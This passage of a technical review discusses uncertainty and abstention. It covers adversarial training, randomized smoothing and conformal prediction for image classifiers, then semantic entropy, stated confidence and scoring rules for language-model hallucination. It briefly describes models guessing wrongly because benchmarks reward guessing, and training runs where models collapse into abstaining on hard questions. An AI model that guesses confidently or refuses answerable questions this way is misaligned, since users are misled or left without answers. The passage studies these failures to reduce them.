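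They also write that under attack, uncertainty no longer separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. That seems too strong, since every AUC under attack is above 0.9 and higher than the same network's AUC on clean images. One likely reason for the higher AUCs is that AutoAttack normally returns an image unchanged if it can't fool the network. The correct predictions are then on unchanged images and the wrong ones mostly on altered images, and these two groups are easier to tell apart than two groups of clean images.

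Even a good ranking isn't enough when about half the predictions are wrong. In another setting of the benchmark, Sournac and colleagues measured the share of attacked images a network could answer with an error rate of 5%. It was 26% for TRADES with weight perturbation, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for TRADES-EMFF. These networks classified between 50% and 55% of the attacked images correctly, so reaching the 5% error rate meant rejecting at least about half of their correct answers.

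### Evidential adversarial training

EV-AT, Sournac and colleagues' own method, trains an evidential network in three steps:

1. For a clean image, the network outputs evidence for each class, a number that is zero or higher. Adding one gives the Dirichlet parameters α.
2. PGD searches within the budget for the altered image that changes log α the most, whether or not the label changes.
3. Training lowers the loss on the clean image together with the difference between the two versions of log α.

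Using logarithms makes the method treat a change from 1 to 2 like a change from 100 to 200. Also, if no value of log α shifts by more than ρ, no class probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2ρ), which is 1.22 for ρ = 0.1. The training doesn't guarantee any particular ρ for a new image, so this bound doesn't prove robustness.

Averaged over the four kinds of image variation and over clean and attacked images, EV-AT had an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUGRC of 6.5%. The best existing method, TRADES with weight perturbation, had 70.3% and 7.7%. But the table suggests EV-AT ranks errors about as well as plain adversarial training. Its lower AUGRC comes mostly from making fewer errors.

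Some of the gain also depends on weight perturbation, which EV-AT includes. In one setting, removing it lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 68.5% and raised AUGRC from 6.7% to 8.2%, close to the existing methods. The Dirichlet distribution may matter less than the method's name implies, since the abstention score is the entropy of the average probabilities. These probabilities are the softmax of log α, so an ordinary network could produce the same kind of score.

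The main results come from attacks aimed at accuracy, such as AutoAttack and PGD. None of these attacks is designed to change the label and lower the entropy together, so the results show only how well the networks abstain when an attacker ignores the threshold.

### Bayesian training that models the attacker

Adversarial training prepares a network for the worst attack that the developer's search finds. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) instead treats the attack as uncertain. The developer specifies a distribution p(x′ | x, w) over the altered images x′ that an attacker might make from x, given the weights w. In the posterior, the usual probability of each training label is replaced by its average over those attacks:

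p(w | D) ∝ p(w) · Πₙ E[ p(yₙ | x′ₙ, w) ]

A weight setting is then plausible only if it predicts the labels well across the range of expected attacks. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case with one attack, treated as certain, and one weight setting.

The table gives accuracy on MNIST when the attacker can make a distortion of up to 2. All the models are Bayesian neural networks trained with variational inference.

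| Training | Clean | PGD | Combined attack on label and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 6% | 53% |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 60% |
| One-step attacks with random noise, half the images clean | 96% | 67% | 84% |
| Mixture of attack types | 97% | 70% | 87% |
| Attacks from a second network | 96% | 60% | 83% |

The adversarial training here used only one-step attacks, so it is a much weaker baseline than Mądry and colleagues' version. Accuracy was also higher under the combined attack than under plain PGD in every row, so the combined attack was not the worst case.

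Another test mixed digits with pictures of clothing and discarded the half with the highest entropy. The attacker raised the entropy of the digits and lowered that of the clothing. The last two kinds of training in the table did best at every strength of attack. This is encouraging for abstention because the attack targeted the entropy score itself, but so far the result has been shown only on small images.

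Proofs are available for much simpler models. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, studied predictions of the form θᵀx, where θ holds the weights. An attacker who can move x by a distance δ can shift the prediction by at most δ‖θ‖, so the worst possible error is

|y − θᵀx| + δ‖θ‖

If the original error is 1, the weights have length 2 and δ is 0.1, the worst error is 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2. Using this formula in the loss gives a posterior that favours smaller weights, and Sabanayagam and colleagues derived limits on the posterior's expected loss on new data under attack. A deep network has no such simple formula for its worst error.

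### Guarantees from voting on noisy copies

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a given image. Certified results match Tramèr's theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while a certified detector had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The detector was also fast enough to use, but its 37% is only half of what the best uncertified classifiers reach at 8/255 against known attacks.

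Randomized smoothing can turn any classifier into a certified one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Classify each copy and count the votes.
3. Calculate a lower limit p, with high statistical confidence, on the share of votes the leading class would get if the voting went on forever.
4. If p is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise, answer with the leading class.

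A change of length r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. The change does most harm if the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to it. In that case, the leading class's share falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. The share stays above one half as long as r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, no change shorter than 0.32 can alter the winner.

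Larger guarantees need many votes. If all 1,000 votes agree and the developer accepts a 0.1% risk of a false guarantee, p is 0.993 and the guaranteed distance is 2.46σ. With 10,000 unanimous votes it is 3.20σ, so ten times the computation extends the guarantee by less than a third. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74. To cover that distance with 10,000 votes, σ would have to be at least 0.54, more than half the distance from black to white, and few classifiers would still recognize an image with that much noise.

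A smoothed model abstains when the vote is too close to call, which can happen with or without an attack. The proof applies to the result of unlimited voting, so a change within the guaranteed distance can't make another class the true winner. It can still bring the vote close enough to one half that a finite sample is inconclusive. Smoothing therefore offers little protection against someone who wants to flood a clinic with referrals by making the model abstain.

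### Guarantees from sets of labels

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single one. The developer records the probability the model gives to the correct label for each held-out image and picks a cutoff that about 90% of these probabilities exceed. For a new image, the set contains every label whose probability is above the cutoff. If new images come from the same source as the held-out ones, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, averaged over images. A set with several labels indicates that the model is uncertain, and the system can pass the image to a person.

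An attack breaks this guarantee because attacked images don't come from the same source. A robust version has to include every label that might have been above the cutoff before the attack. Smoothing makes this possible by limiting how far an attacker can move a label's average probability over the noisy copies. If the average is p after a change of length r, it was at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ) before.

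The table works through an example with σ = 0.25 and a cutoff of 0.2.

| Label | Average probability now | Highest possible before a change of 0.125 | Highest possible before a change of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Dog | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Deer | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Horse | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Without protection, the set contains only "cat". Protection against a change of 0.125 adds "dog" and "deer", and protection against 0.25 adds "horse", so the set no longer excludes any class. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.25 spread over every value is little more than one brightness step in each. Using 1,000 noisy copies also takes 1,000 runs of the network, and a strict guarantee needs a further allowance for the finite number of copies.

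The guarantee is also weaker than it may look to a developer who wants to answer automatically whenever the set has a single label, because it covers the average over all images, including those with large sets. If 60% of images get a single label and the sets miss the correct label for 10% of all images, every miss could fall among the single-label answers, and one in six of those answers would be wrong.

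## Judging when to trust a language model's answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, but a language model can express the same answer as many different strings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Predictive entropy computed over strings can therefore be high even when nearly all the probability is on answers with the same meaning.

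Ensembles are also hard to use with large language models, because few developers can afford to train such a model five times. Most scores instead compare several answers from one model, which differ because the tokens are chosen randomly. The answers all come from the same set of weights, and *Semantic Energy* (2025) classifies their spread as aleatoric uncertainty only.

### The scores in use

Token probabilities take the least computation to use as a confidence score, but their product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a ten-token answer about 0.35. Researchers often average the log-probability per token instead, which gives both answers the same score.

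Stated confidence is a number the model generates when prompted to rate its confidence, such as "90 out of 100". Anyone can get it through a chat window, but the number is itself generated text and need not match the token probabilities. In a related method, P(True), the user prompts the model with several of its own answers and a question about whether one of them is true, then uses the probability of the token for "true" as the measure of confidence.

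Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning:

1. Ask the same question several times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model usually judges this.
3. Treat each group's share of the answers as its probability, and compute the entropy of the shares.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers ten times. Seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

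−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.80 nats

If a language model is asked for Australia's capital ten times and all ten answers mean Canberra, their semantic entropy, which measures how much they vary in meaning, is 0. If no two answers have the same wording, the entropy of the strings is 2.30 nats whether or not they agree in meaning, so it can't be used to tell if they agree. But semantic entropy is also 0 if all ten answers mean Sydney, which is wrong.

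### The 2024 study

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues ran the main test of this score in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They used six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The test had 400 questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They withheld background passages because the models made too few mistakes when given them.

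For each question, they graded one answer generated with little randomness and sampled ten more to compute the score. The table gives the AUC for telling wrong answers from right ones, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal features | 0.687 |

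The trained classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in today's models. Counting answers, as in the Canberra example, worked about as well as the main version of semantic entropy, which weights answers by their token probabilities.

The method sometimes grouped answers incorrectly. For example, when asked when a television service launched, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method put these in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable.

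To test semantic entropy on longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people. They split the text into 150 factual claims, turned each claim into questions and had GPT-4 answer the questions again. Semantic entropy again had the best AUC, although P(True) was slightly more accurate after they discarded the 20% of claims that looked least reliable.

The score is meant to detect only confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change with the random seed. It isn't designed to catch misconceptions the model learned from its training data.

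### Repeating the same mistake

Language models often give the same wrong answer each time they are sampled. *Semantic Energy* reports that in some datasets, the model was wrong on nearly half of the questions where all its sampled answers agreed. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and found an AUC of only 0.58. Classifiers that read the model's internal features scored 0.77 to 0.92, but they need labelled examples and may not work on new kinds of question. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore combines such a classifier with entropy, though it tested only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

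The amount of disagreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which divides the logits just as temperature scaling does. In *HACK* (2025), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 increased the number of wrong answers that looked certain. Samples can also disagree when the model looks certain. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small model that answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of zero, yet gave D, A, B, D and C when sampled five times. A token with a probability of almost 1 would hardly ever change under the same settings, so the five samples were probably drawn with more random settings. A developer has to fix the temperature before choosing a threshold.

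Refusals need separate treatment because ten replies of "I don't know" also agree perfectly and so have low entropy. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that as training makes models admit ignorance more often, low entropy becomes a weaker sign that an answer contains a fact.

Semantic entropy also multiplies the computation needed for each answer. The model generates ten extra answers, and grouping them can take up to 90 checks of whether one answer implies another. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids the sampling by estimating the score from the model's internal features, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate to reduce the computation.

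### Do current models know when they are wrong?

The reliability of stated confidence varies a good deal between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined answers to questions that required finding evidence. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of at least 90. Their average confidence was 98.5, which would mean about two errors if the model were calibrated, but 21 answers were wrong (17%). Nearly all of the model's answers fell in this range, so a threshold on stated confidence could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

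*ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored models on multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.103, and was somewhat underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367. Two models beat the only human tester, which is weak evidence about how models compare with people in general. Larger models and longer reasoning usually helped, but newer models weren't always better calibrated.

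A model's confidence can help predict whether it will succeed, even on problems near the limit of its ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance for each. They removed 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the remaining 87. Its estimates separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.714. Ranking these problems was harder because the model had already left out those it thought it was unlikely to settle.

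Another way to test a model is to let it decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of this kind with 6,000 factual questions for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining neither raises nor lowers it. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero at the test's launch in November 2025, and that the best scored 13. Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy, and the top score on that version is 54.

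Readers can work out from the published figures how two leading models got their scores. The "Declined" column includes a few partial answers, which the error rate leaves out.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (score 54) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (score 46) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two-thirds of the time instead of declining to answer, compared with 11% for Carbon. If a wrong answer lost less than about half the points a right one earns, Fable 5.1 would score higher.

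Language models seem to use their confidence when deciding whether to decline a question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) first measured GPT-4o's confidence on four-option questions, then let it abstain without suggesting a confidence threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often on questions where its confidence had been low, and confidence affected abstention about ten times as much as alternatives such as question difficulty. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may behave differently.

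### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models still guess when unsure, rather than abstain, because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so a model scores best by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded this way. Developers choose models and training methods by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

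Their remedy is to write the penalty into the question. For a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p > t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. This is Chow's rule with the costs stated to the model.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple check in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The "net score" in the table subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

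| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Net score | Net score, penalty stated | Net score, penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, even though it prevented many errors. Stating the penalty raised every net score, which means the models could adjust to it, but they didn't adjust enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

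The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from tests. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but ran no experiment to separate them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds a third cause, which is that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones. Changing the benchmarks wouldn't affect those ratings.

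Like Chow's rule, a stated threshold works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold, so a model that handles stated penalties well might still guess in ordinary use.

Training experiments support the argument's claim about rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that after about 3% of one training stage was devoted to tasks with this kind of reward, confident errors fell while accuracy on questions the model could answer stayed roughly stable.

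Rewards for training a model to abstain are easy to get wrong. *KARL* (2026) describes models that collapse into abstaining when a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The training method compares each answer with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If seven of eight answers are wrong and one is an abstention, the average is −0.875. The abstention scores above that, so training reinforces it. On a hard question, the model may learn to abstain before it ever finds the right answer.

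Some leaderboards have started to reward models for declining to answer instead of answering wrongly. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 5% of its main index on how rarely models give a wrong answer when they lack the right one, and 10% on accuracy on the same questions.

### When the wording changes

A model's confidence shouldn't depend on details that don't change what a question asks. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for "Is A larger than B?", it should give "no" the same probability for "Is A no larger than B?" In its Decision Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) checks this on 120 questions by negating them, reordering the options or swapping their labels, then comparing the probabilities. Two other tests in the index phrase the "I don't know" option in ten different ways, so a model can't do well only by responding to one familiar phrase.

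A model's answers can vary even when the wording of the question stays the same. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes putting the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the charity found a handful of clear inconsistencies. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scores 92.4% on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often a model gets easy questions right every time. Ten samples would often miss such lapses. If a model gets a question wrong once in 100 tries, ten answers have only about a 10% chance of including an error.

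Farquhar and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question as well as repeating it, as a form of cross-examination. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) turn a similar idea into a score in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*. The score is the average change in the answer probabilities under small rewordings, minus a multiple of the predictive entropy. A positive score means that the answer is less stable than the model's confidence suggests.

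The average can hide a deliberate change. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, which is an entropy of 0.20 nats. Nine rewordings don't change the probability, and a tenth lowers it to 0.05. The average change is 0.09, so with a multiple of 1 the score is 0.09 − 0.20 = −0.11, and the answer isn't flagged. Someone who wanted the wrong answer would use the tenth wording, and the model would then answer "no" with a confidence of 0.95. Hiremath and Hiremath offer a proof that their score limits the worst-case error, but one step replaces the largest change with the average change, which can be much smaller, so the limit doesn't follow.
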